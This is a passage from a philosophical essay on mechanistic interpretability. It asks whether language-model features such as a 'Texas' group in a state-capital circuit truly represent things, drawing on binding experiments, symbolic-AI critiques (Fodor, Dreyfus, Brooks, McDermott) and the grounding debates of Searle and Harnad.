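The mathematical description also applies to networks with very different inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures. A table of token vectors for Nanda's transformer would not have helped us understand that network. But knowing that a network adds isn't enough to know how it adds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism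 for the same task.

This weakens the argument from success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Nanda and colleagues' circuit as a faithful explanation, and it would be a miracle if a network with no structure suited to the task got almost every unseen sum right. But the structure it must share with the task is that of a clock face, and someone who reads the circuit only causally can accept that. Success doesn't show whether an angle stands for 5 or 17, or which of several adequate mechanisms a network uses. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that match perfectly, which is a further reason to doubt that a good layer-by-layer match identifies a single computation.

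Ramsey's challenge gives a different result. The circle of angles resembles a map, because the network adds angles in place of numbers and relies on the correspondence between them to get its answers. This gives the circle a stronger claim to being a representation than a firing pin has, so Ramsey could consistently accept that the circuit contains representations. But the match between the two structures is what explains the circuit's answers, and we can describe that match without claiming that either structure is about the other.

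### From Dallas to Austin

A purely causal reading is hardest to defend for a circuit that recalls facts about the world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The sentence doesn't mention Texas, so they wanted to know whether the model identifies the state first or goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

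Researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a small number of active features, chosen from 30 million. For a single prompt, they could then estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features for Dallas activated a group labelled "Texas", more strongly when features for "state" were also active. The features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, these two groups activated the features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also influenced the Austin features directly.

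To test the middle step, the researchers switched off the Texas features in the original model and added features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", those for British Columbia "Victoria", those for China "Beijing", and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople". Some of the swaps to places other than American states needed a stronger intervention.

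The Kobe Bryant experiment only removed latents one at a time. Here the researchers also traced the connections between the groups, and the swaps confirm the middle step much more directly. But Lindsey and colleagues say their methods give a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this example is clearer than most.

Suppose we replace the labels with numbers. Group 12 raises group 40, and groups 40 and 31 raise group 77, which raises the score of one token. Replacing group 40 with group 52 gives a different token the highest score. This is still a mechanistic explanation of the outputs in these runs. It shows which parts acted on which, and a programmer could use it to reproduce the swaps. But someone who knew only this wouldn't know why these particular tokens scored highest, or what would happen if we swapped in a group that nobody had tried.

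Egan's account works less well here than for modular addition. The circuit computes a function, but that function is little more than a table pairing one item with another. Without the words "state" and "capital", nothing shows what the entries have in common, as the trigonometric identities do for modular addition. Egan could reply that an explanation can be correct even when the function is uninteresting, and that the gloss identifies the ability being explained. That is fair, but then most of what we learned from the circuit is in the gloss.

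### Predicting a swap that nobody has tried

The best argument for saying what the parts represent is that the labels let us predict results that a list of past interventions doesn't imply. Once we know that one group of features is for Texas and another is for California, we can predict that a group for Ohio will produce "Columbus". We can also predict answers to other questions. If the California features replace the Texas ones, a question about the governor of the state containing Dallas should get the name of California's governor.

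Her reply could be that "Texas" abbreviates a causal regularity. To be convincing, she has to state the regularity, and for the swaps she can do it without mentioning states or capitals:

1. Run the model on another prompt of the same form, and record its answer.
2. Find the features that play the middle role in that run, between those for the city and those for the answer.
3. Put them in place of the corresponding features in the Dallas run. The model should now give the recorded answer.

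This rule covers Ohio, China and the Byzantine Empire. It also works for questions about governors, as long as both prompts ask for a governor. It follows the usual logic of an interchange intervention, and we can apply it without knowing what any of the words mean.

But the rule requires running the model for every prediction, whereas someone who knows the label can make predictions from an atlas. They can also predict which other passages will activate the features. These might describe the Alamo, mention the Lone Star State or be in Finnish. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features form because many different descriptions of the same thing call for similar continuations, so a model predicts text better if it treats them alike. If this is right, the passages that activate the Texas features may have no words in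 common, and the best short description of those passages is that they are about Texas.

So she has to mention Texas to state this regularity in any useful form. But she mentions it to describe the passages, which are about Texas because of how people use language. She doesn't have to add that the features are about Texas too. Similarly, a chemist has to mention acids to say when litmus paper turns red, but she doesn't have to think the paper represents acidity.

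The answers need a similar description. Columbus is the capital of Ohio, but "Columbus" is also the word that the training text usually gives when it names Ohio's capital. The two descriptions can fit different words when the world changes. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and went back to the name Astana in 2022. A model trained only on text from 2021 would presumably have kept answering "Nur-Sultan", because the change of name wouldn't have affected its circuit. The training text is therefore a better basis for predicting the model's answers than the current facts are.

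Williams and colleagues could answer that this gives them what they wanted, since she has matched internal states with states of the United States and used the match to explain how the model gets capitals right. But they define a representation as having the *function* of encoding information, and the swaps don't test for functions. They show what the features respond to and what they affect. The explanation therefore needs labels for the groups, but we can take these labels as descriptions of the features' causes and effects.

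### Explaining a wrong answer

Suppose instead that the model answers "Albany" to the question about Dallas. The New York features may be active where the Texas features should be, or the Texas features may be active but the step from the state to its capital goes wrong. The labels let us distinguish these faults and predict further mistakes. In the first case, the model should also name New York's governor when asked for the governor of the state containing Dallas, but it should still answer correctly when asked directly for the capital of Texas. In the second case, it should get the governor right and the capital of Texas wrong.

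We seem to need content here, because the first diagnosis seems to imply that an internal state is false. Baker and colleagues give a similar account of a hand that grasps at empty air. To find the cause, they suggest looking for an internal state that had the effects it would have had if an object were there, and they call this state a misrepresentation.

The same method works without saying what the features represent. Someone who treats the features only as causes can note that the ones active for Dallas are usually active for Buffalo and Rochester. She can then replace them with the features active for Houston and see whether this corrects the model's answers to many different questions about Dallas. If it does, she has found the fault. She needs a map of the United States to tell which answers are correct, but she doesn't have to judge whether the features are correct.

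Another example from Baker and colleagues is harder for her to explain. Stimulating the right neurons in a frog might make it snap at a worm that isn't there, and a stroke might also change how it catches prey. Both change the frog's behaviour by changing its brain, but only the stimulation seems to work through what the neurons represent. Baker and colleagues conclude that representation involves more than a causal effect on behaviour. That seems right, but the two kinds of change also differ in their pattern of effects. Swapping in the California features gives the answers appropriate to California across many questions, while random damage to the same layer would probably give scattered errors. She can describe both patterns, as long as her causal account covers many inputs.

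She can say that the New York features led to false answers, but not that the features themselves were *false* of Dallas. That difference could matter if an internal state were false while every answer that depended on it was correct. For example, the model might place a city in the wrong US state and still answer correctly through the direct route from city to capital. She can describe this too, as an internal state that would produce mistakes if the direct route were missing. So she can explain the state-capital circuit's correct answers and diagnose its errors without the representational reading.

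### Finding and communicating circuits

Researchers rely more on meaning when they look for circuits, though how much varies. They can find induction heads with random tokens, where meaning couldn't help. Nanda and colleagues found their circuit for modular addition by looking for patterns that repeat as the input number increases, which requires putting the inputs in numerical order. If someone shuffled the numbers' names, the network would work just as well, but the repeating pattern would disappear from the analysis. For multiplication, researchers have to order the numbers by their exponents first. They therefore have to know or work out how the inputs are related, but they needn't assume that the network's parts represent anything.

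The labels of internal features mattered in explaining the state-capital circuit. Lindsey and colleagues could calculate the connections between features without labels, but they used the labels to decide which features to group together. One could try to group features by their connections alone, but with 30 million features to choose from, it is hard to see how anyone would have thought to look for a middle step without first noticing that Texas links Dallas to Austin.

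Researchers most need to say what a circuit's parts represent when they communicate what they have found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think communication is part of explaining, because a good explanation compresses the observations into something a person can understand, and which explanation is best depends partly on the concepts that person already has. By that standard, the version with numbered groups hardly explains the circuit at all. It is useless to most readers, just as a list of planetary positions is useless to someone who wants to know why there are seasons. But the two versions give the same results for every intervention that both describe, so the longer, numbered one isn't wrong or incomplete about how the circuit works.

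Egan's gloss is important here, but it can also mislead readers. Unlike "Group 40", the name "Texas" suggests something beyond the experiments done on the features, namely that they also affect answers about cattle, oil and the annexation of 1845. Readers may take this for granted, although the swaps with capitals didn't test it.

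## Are features symbols, so that objections to symbolic AI apply?

Someone can accept that the Texas features represent Texas and still deny that they work like words in an inner language. In the first decades of AI, most researchers tried to build intelligence by programming computers to manipulate symbols, and critics attacked nearly every part of that project. Some of those criticisms may apply to features only if features are symbols, but others don't depend on symbols.

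### What a symbol system is

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, gave the standard definition of a *physical symbol system* in 1976. Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, and can combine them into larger expressions. It also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect the thing, or to behave in ways that depend on the thing. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

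Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the part about combination more precise in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). On their view, a complex thought contains simpler parts, as a sentence contains words, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. For example, anyone who accepts "P and Q" can infer "P", and the inference works the same way whatever P and Q are about.

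A symbol is a discrete, reusable token that can be part of a larger expression, in a system whose operations respond to the expression's structure. Features are reusable, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on Japanese text and on photographs. Their activations vary continuously, but that doesn't rule out their being discrete. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, and the chip can still handle discrete symbols because its circuits push every voltage back towards one of two standard levels. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so discreteness would have to come from how later layers use the feature.

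The condition about structure is harder to meet. (Designation raises a separate problem about what connects an internal state to the world.)

### Who loves whom

Suppose a network has a feature for John with the direction $(1,0)$ and a feature for Mary with the direction $(0,1)$. If it represents sentences by adding these directions, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both become $(1,1)$, so the sum shows who is involved but not who loves whom. A feature for loving wouldn't help, because it would be equally active in both cases.

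The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Give each role a direction as well, say agent $= (1,0)$ and patient $= (0,1)$, and *bind* each name to its role by multiplying every number in the name by every number in the role. This operation is the outer product, written $\otimes$, and the result is a small table of numbers. Adding the tables for "John loves Mary" gives

$$
\text{John}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{Mary}\otimes\text{patient}=
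\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=
\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

For "Mary loves John", the same steps give

$$
\text{Mary}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{John}\otimes\text{patient}=
\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=
\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

These *tensor product representations* differ, and a later layer can find who does the loving by multiplying either table by the agent direction. The result is $(1,0)$, or John, for the first table and $(0,1)$, or Mary, for the second. The same multiplication works for any name, so it is an operation that responds to structure.

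The scheme needs large tables. If names take 100 numbers and roles take 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers and a sentence inside another sentence takes 10,000. The scheme can also become imprecise. If the patient direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$, multiplying the table for "John loves Mary" by the agent direction would give $(1, 0.6)$, which is John with 0.6 of Mary mixed in. A different reading direction would remove the mixture, unless there were more roles than dimensions.

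A list of active features is therefore not yet a structured representation. A transformer does have some built-in structure, because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each token position. Mathematically, this is a tensor product with one role per position. But position isn't the same as grammatical role: John comes last in "Mary is loved by John", but he is the one who loves. Separate positions also don't help when the model has to gather information about several people at one position, such as the end of a question.

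Tensor products would also be easy to miss with an SAE. In the example, the directions for John as agent and John as patient are perpendicular, so an SAE might give each pairing its own latent. The list of active latents would then distinguish the two sentences, but the directions would not show that both latents concern John.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against *connectionism*, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They pointed out that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, an ability they called *systematicity*. A symbol system has this ability because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. They concluded that a network can explain systematicity only if it has structured expressions, and that such a network is only a way of building a symbol system, so the symbolic theory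 remains the real theory of thought.

Smolensky thought tensor products avoided this problem. A theorist can identify parts in the table for "John loves Mary", but the network operates on the individual numbers. He expected symbolic rules to describe such a network only approximately, as Newton's laws describe the motion of matter.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product can't function as symbols. In a written sentence, the word "John" is physically present and can have effects. In a tensor product, only the sum is present, and the theorist calculates "John as agent" from it. They also wanted an explanation of why systematicity is guaranteed, but one can easily wire up a network that handles "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

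Interventions partly answer this. A researcher can subtract John ⊗ agent from the table and add Mary ⊗ agent. If a later layer reads the agent role, its output will change, which is as good a reason to assign the component a causal role as there is for any other feature. But one can split the same sum into parts in many ways. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for mapping a system onto an algorithm may allow too many claims about what the system represents. Such rules may also allow too many claims about symbols. The best evidence would show that a trained network handles names and roles separately without anyone having designed it to.

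### Binding in language models

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for this kind of separation in LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. They told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They hypothesized that the model marks each name and its country with a shared *binding ID*, and answers the question by finding the country with the same ID as the name.

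They proposed that the model attaches these IDs by simple addition. For the pair with ID $k$, the activations at the name $e$ and the country $a$ would be

$$
f_E(e)+b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k)
$$

Addition would fail if everything were in one list, because the sum would be the same no matter which name had which ID. It works here because the model keeps each name and country at its own token position.

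To test the hypothesis, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many prompts. They then added and subtracted this difference to exchange the countries' IDs. The model swapped Alice's and Bob's cities in its answers, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Exchanging the names' IDs had the same effect. Exchanging both at once brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, as expected if only the match between IDs matters. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

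The IDs were also reusable. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent, the model scored 88 per cent using IDs estimated from the same task and 71 per cent using IDs from a task about coloured shapes. This is good reason to think the IDs don't depend on the particular names and countries. But the IDs aren't discrete. Mixtures of two IDs also worked as IDs, and the model confused pairs whose IDs were too close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

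Later work makes the IDs look less like arbitrary tags. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace that encodes the order in which the pairs appear and that causally affects binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, then showed that order alone isn't enough for longer lists. One of their examples uses two texts:

| Place in the list | Original text | Other text |
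|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The original question is what Tim loves. The other text comes with a question about Ann, and the researchers patch the activation from the end of that question into the original run. If the activation means "second in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

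Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of twenty, the model relied on an item's position at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, this mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from positions near the right one. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the model's output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. These results are hard to reconcile with treating the IDs as ordinary memory addresses, because a computer retrieves the tenth item in memory as reliably as the first.

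Binding can also develop alongside cruder methods. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", then asked for the value of a variable. The programs had 17 lines, and the model had to trace up to four assignments while ignoring irrelevant ones. Early in training it guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then rose to 56 per cent, mostly by picking numbers from the first two lines, and finally to more than 99.9 per cent.

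Wu and colleagues traced a number from one assignment to the next by changing it at the start of the chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network was reusing some of its machinery. Swapping only the part of an activation that encoded a number had the intended effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the part that encoded a variable's name did so in 87 per cent. But the shortcut for the first line never disappeared, and the model kept using it when the shortcut gave the right answer and overrode it otherwise. A symbolic interpreter would follow the same procedure for every line.

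Most of these tasks are very artificial. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies how models track objects that change places, acknowledges that the boxes in its task have single-letter names and that only one swap ever takes place. It also warns that its methods assume roughly linear representations and could underestimate a mechanism that works differently. So the experiments show that models can bind, but not how much they rely on binding when they process ordinary text.

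### Rules that apply to any token

Besides binding things together, a symbol system should apply a rule to things it has never seen combined. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests this with sequences such as "cat dog cat", which follows the pattern ABA, and "dog cat cat", which follows ABB. After two examples of a pattern, Llama3-70B correctly completed a third made of new, arbitrary words 95 per cent of the time.

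Both sequences end in "cat", but "cat" has role A in one and role B in the other. By patching between prompts like these, the researchers could look for activations that carried the role rather than the word. They describe three stages. Attention heads in early layers compare the words in each example and produce an activation that depends on the last word's role. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the word that fills it. Removing any one of the three groups of heads destroyed the model's performance, while control removals did so only after almost every head was gone.

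This is closer to symbol manipulation than anything a list of SAE latents shows. But the activations for A and B still contained traces of the particular words, and Yang and colleagues say the model probably carries out their three-stage procedure only approximately. They suggest the traces might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of task and estimated the average difference between activations for ABA and ABB. They then added this difference to an activation and recorded how often the answer switched to the one the other pattern required, which they call the *flip rate*. In one experiment, the flip rate was 98 per cent when every word could play either role during training, but close to zero when each word always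 played the same role. Even in the second case, the network got nearly all the ordinary test questions right, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has learned an abstract rule.

A larger vocabulary, more training examples and more rules all raised the flip rate. With a 100-word vocabulary, the rate was 5 per cent for networks trained on two rules and 95 per cent for networks trained on ten. The architecture mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention reached 100 per cent with a large enough vocabulary. Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that neural networks don't guarantee systematicity, but training on varied data can produce at least some of it.

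The result is limited evidence for symbols. The small transformers reproduced only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages and used a different method to apply the rule. The flip rate also tests only a single choice between two patterns. It shows that the network has a reusable internal quantity for that choice, which works with unfamiliar words, but not that the network can combine such quantities into larger expressions.

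Together, the experiments favour Smolensky's position over both sides of the dilemma. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports tensor products, up to a linear transformation, in a wide range of models. It concludes that symbols are central to how networks work but that networks implement symbol systems only approximately. The errors in language models depend on what the symbols mean and where they are in a list, so someone who knew only the symbolic description would fail to predict them. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that real computers are imperfect too, but a computer's rare errors don't depend on the meaning or position of its symbols.

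On a weaker view, symbols are mainly tools for communication. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that they characterise the processes that make up thought but aren't its building blocks. This fits a label on an SAE latent well, but is harder to square with the binding experiments, where the network itself seems to use something like a tag or a variable.

### Dreyfus on relevance

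The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that symbolic AI programmers wrongly assumed they could break down everything people know into separate facts, each with the same meaning in every situation, and connect them by rules. In one of his examples, taken from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a story about a child looking for his toys includes the sentence "The box was in the pen," where "pen" means a playpen. A programmer could add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but the program would then need another rule to tell it when size matters, and so on without end. People don't need these rules because they already understand the situation.

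Nobody writes such rules for a language model. By the time the model has processed "pen", attention has mixed in information from the earlier words, so the active features can already depend on the story. Beckmann and Queloz point out that training makes a network draw a distinction only if doing so helps it predict the right output. Training therefore builds what counts as relevant into the weights, and the model doesn't have to look it up in a list of facts.

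The strong feature hypothesis resembles the view Dreyfus criticized. Someone who expects a complete catalogue of features, each with one fixed content, is assuming something very like context-free facts. Dreyfus's argument is a reason to doubt that such a catalogue exists, but the network could work without one.

In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a different worry about neural networks. Any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, and a network will learn the one we want only if it relies on the similarities that matter to us. Li and Webb's experiment is a simple example. Some of their networks learned which words went in which role rather than the pattern the researchers were interested in, and did well until the roles changed. This objection doesn't depend on any claim about symbols, and it applies to any feature that a researcher has tested only on familiar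 inputs.

### Brooks on central models

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned whether an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world. Conventional robots built a description of their surroundings, used it to make a plan and then acted. Brooks built his robots from simple layers that each connected sensing to action. One layer avoided obstacles and another made the robot wander. No part of the robot held a complete description of the room. If the robot needed a wall's location, it could sense the wall again. An observer might say the robot had a map or a goal, but Brooks thought this was only the observer's description.

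A language model can't look at the room, but attention lets it retrieve information about Tim from the text when a question about him comes up, so it doesn't have to keep an up-to-date summary of everyone in the story. Wu and colleagues' probing experiments suggest something similar for programs, since their network seemed to track what it needed for the answer rather than the complete state of the program. In these cases Brooks's alternative is possible, and correct answers alone don't show that the network has a central model.

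Brooks's robots are evidence that some competent behaviour doesn't need a central model, but they don't rule out such models in neural networks. Othello-GPT, for example, keeps track of the state of each square on the board, and changing its record of those states changes its moves as one would expect. Features don't presuppose a central model. A robot layer that avoids obstacles could contain a quantity that rises as a wall gets closer, and researchers could study that quantity as a feature without assuming it was part of a map.

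### Van Gelder's governor

Timothy van Gelder's objection was about time. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve, over and over again. James Watt's governor does the job without any such steps. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, and their movement partly closes the steam valve. Van Gelder described the angle $\theta$ of the arms by

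$$
\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=(n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}
$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ a gearing constant, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ friction. The angle depends on the speed at every moment, and the speed depends on the angle through the valve. Van Gelder thought that cognition might work like this, in which case dividing it into steps that manipulate symbols would misdescribe it. He also denied that the angle represents the speed, partly because the two match in a simple way only once the system has settled down.

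Language models have continuous activations, but they lack the continuous interaction that the argument relies on. Their layers run in a fixed order, and later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single pass. When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of its input, which creates a feedback loop that proceeds one token at a time. Dividing the computation into steps is therefore accurate for a transformer, whether or not it is for a brain.

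The continuous values still matter. Binding IDs that are close together become hard to distinguish, and a signal for the middle of a long list spreads over the neighbouring positions. A description that mentioned only "item nine" would not explain why the model sometimes answers with item eight. Van Gelder's advice to study how quantities change and interact is good here, even though his objection to computational steps fails.

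### McDermott on wishful names

The objection to symbolic AI that seems most likely to apply to features came from within the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs could do. Renaming those parts would not change what the programs did. He suggested that a programmer call the procedure "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

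Features differ from the symbols McDermott criticized because they arise in training and researchers label them afterwards. McDermott's programmers named something they intended to build, and chose the name according to what they hoped it would be. Beckmann and Queloz note that some features may not correspond to any human concept. The latents in an SAE are identified only by numbers at first, which automatically satisfies McDermott's advice. Any name researchers then give a latent is a hypothesis, which they can test and possibly refute using new inputs and the effects of steering, as they tested the label for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

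But the words still come from the researchers, and they can suggest more than the tests have shown. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an influential claim that BERT processes the surface properties of text first, then grammar, then meaning. Programmers deliberately built older language software to work in those stages. Using the same names for BERT can suggest that it works the same way, but the evidence was only that classifiers, called probes, recovered some kinds of property more accurately from some layers than from others.

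The risk is greatest when the label names an ability. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" specifies what a latent is supposed to track, and activity on a few passages about other bridges can count against it. "Understanding" and "reasoning" name abilities that involve much more than being active on the right inputs. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model with a feature for the bridge has a basic form of conceptual understanding, because it connects many different descriptions of the same thing. They at least say what they mean by the word, so a sceptic can replace it with "connects many descriptions" and check whether the evidence supports that. Similarly, Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers agree with the text, but note that they use the word only for brevity.

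We can test the word "symbol" the same way, by renaming Yang and colleagues' "symbol abstraction heads" as "group 1". The experiments still show that these heads respond to which words match, that their output depends much less on what the words are, and that later heads depend on this output to complete the pattern. These are substantial findings about how the model follows a rule, but they don't settle whether group 1 does what symbols do in human reasoning. Evidence for that would have to include results from tasks in which the model combines roles and rules into expressions that are new to it.

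## Do objections to internal content as such apply?

Renaming a latent to "G0034" changes nothing in the network. Some philosophers would add that the old name was the latent's only content, because no state inside such a machine has content of its own. If they are right, features have no content of their own either, even though they differ from symbols.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out characters that make good answers, although he knows no Chinese. The argument runs as follows:

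1. A computer running a program responds only to the form of its symbols.
2. Searle could do everything the program does without understanding what any symbol means.
3. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The answers do mean something to the people outside, and Searle called this kind of meaning *derived*. A written order for noodles is about noodles only because readers take it that way, whereas your wish for noodles is about noodles whether or not anyone interprets it.

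Searle could do a neural network's arithmetic just as he could match shapes in the Chinese room. In 1990 he replaced the room with a gym full of people who know no Chinese and together carry out the operations of a network's units and connections.

Suppose Searle, in his Chinese room, runs Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and repeats the Golden Gate Bridge steering experiment. He never learns that it has to do with a bridge, but the steering works exactly as it did at Anthropic. Searle grants that the room produces the right answers mechanically, so his argument can't count against the causal reading.

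The Chinese room argument also counts less directly against the representational reading than it may seem to. The man's ignorance shows that he doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't settle whether a number on his worksheet is about a bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, complain that Searle left "understanding" unexplained, and they ask only whether a machine's internal states can be about things. Searle would have rejected this separation, since he later argued that a state has content of its own only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. By that standard, the latent has no content of its own unless Claude could be conscious, and no ablation or patching experiment would settle whether it could be.

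### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up Searle's worry about meaning but not the part about understanding. In 1990 he asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more words, so the learner might know exactly which strings follow which and never discover which one names horses. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to things outside the dictionary. Otherwise, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) puts his point, the symbols mean no more to the system than the words in a book mean to the book.

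Unlike Searle, Harnad thought a machine could solve the symbol grounding problem. A neural network would learn to sort sensory inputs into categories, such as horses and striped things, and symbols would name the categories. The system could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it saw.

Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, but a language model trained on text seems to be in the same position as the dictionary learner. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to words and promote other words. Someone with only the dictionary could know all such connections, and could predict what would happen if a printer swapped two entries. Harnad's argument is therefore compatible with the causal reading of the features, and counts only against the claim that they are about Texas.

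The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a harder case because it is also active on photographs of the bridge. But Harnad requires a grounded system to be able to pick out and interact with the things its symbols name, which takes more than responding to pictures of them.

### Grounding vectors in text

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model doesn't need cameras or limbs. They first distinguish five things people call grounding: a representation's connection to things in the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to a body of knowledge, or to what two speakers have agreed to mean. Harnad's learner lacks only the first, which they call *referential grounding*.

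On their account, a state is grounded in a thing if it carries information about the thing and if evolution, learning or training kept the state for that reason. This is a teleosemantic theory in which training can take the place of evolution. The information can reach the model indirectly. For example, people looked at the Golden Gate Bridge and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote.

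For the history of selection, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers train a chatbot further to give helpful, harmless and accurate answers. If a direction in the network helps the model state the bridge's length correctly, and fine-tuning preserves the direction for this reason, then the direction is about the bridge, because whether the answer was correct depended on the bridge. They argue more tentatively that training to predict text is sometimes enough, especially in board games, where keeping track of the board helps the model predict the next move.

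In a blog post about the final version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a body isn't enough either. A model that receives images may have learned to track only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot that obeys its commands doesn't change what the model's states are about. They are more hopeful about recent robot models, whose training combines images, movements and results. By their standard, the bridge latent's response to photographs doesn't settle whether it is grounded.

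Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people, too, learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, but this comparison is open to challenge. Harnad replies that a book can teach you about quarks only because you didn't learn all your words from books. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training preserves the statistical patterns in texts but not the ties between a claim and the particular evidence for it, whereas a student can go back to the page where she read about quarks. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on other people's reports.

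Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the appeal to selection. Teleosemantics is convincing for a frog, because a frog whose fly detector keeps responding to shadows goes hungry. But a chatbot's training rewards text that people approve of. Suppose the raters all believe that the bridge opened in 1939, when it opened in 1937. Training will then favour "1939", and the internal states it preserves will track what the raters believe. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is only borrowed from the raters.

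I think this is a good objection to grounding by ratings, but it doesn't cover all the training that developers now do. They also train models to write programs that must pass tests and to solve mathematical problems with checkable answers, where nobody's opinion decides the reward. On this theory, a model's states may more plausibly be about programs than about bridges.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes no position on whether language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. For interpretability, grounding would at least give us a reason to call some of a latent's activity mistaken. The theory also depends on the causal findings because, as Landau and Keren point out, basing content on function requires knowing which later components use a state, and circuit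 research can find that out.

### Grounding by structure

Another reply to Searle and Harnad is that the relations among internal states can give them meaning. Piantadosi (2024) uses *Church encoding*, a technique from logic, to explain how meaning could arise in a system of vectors or symbols. In its simplest use, the number 2 is the instruction "do it twice" and 3 is "do it three times". Following the first instruction and then the second means doing it five times, which is the instruction for 5. These instructions behave as numbers do without anyone assigning them a meaning. If that is enough for meaning, Searle was wrong to think that form contributes nothing to it.

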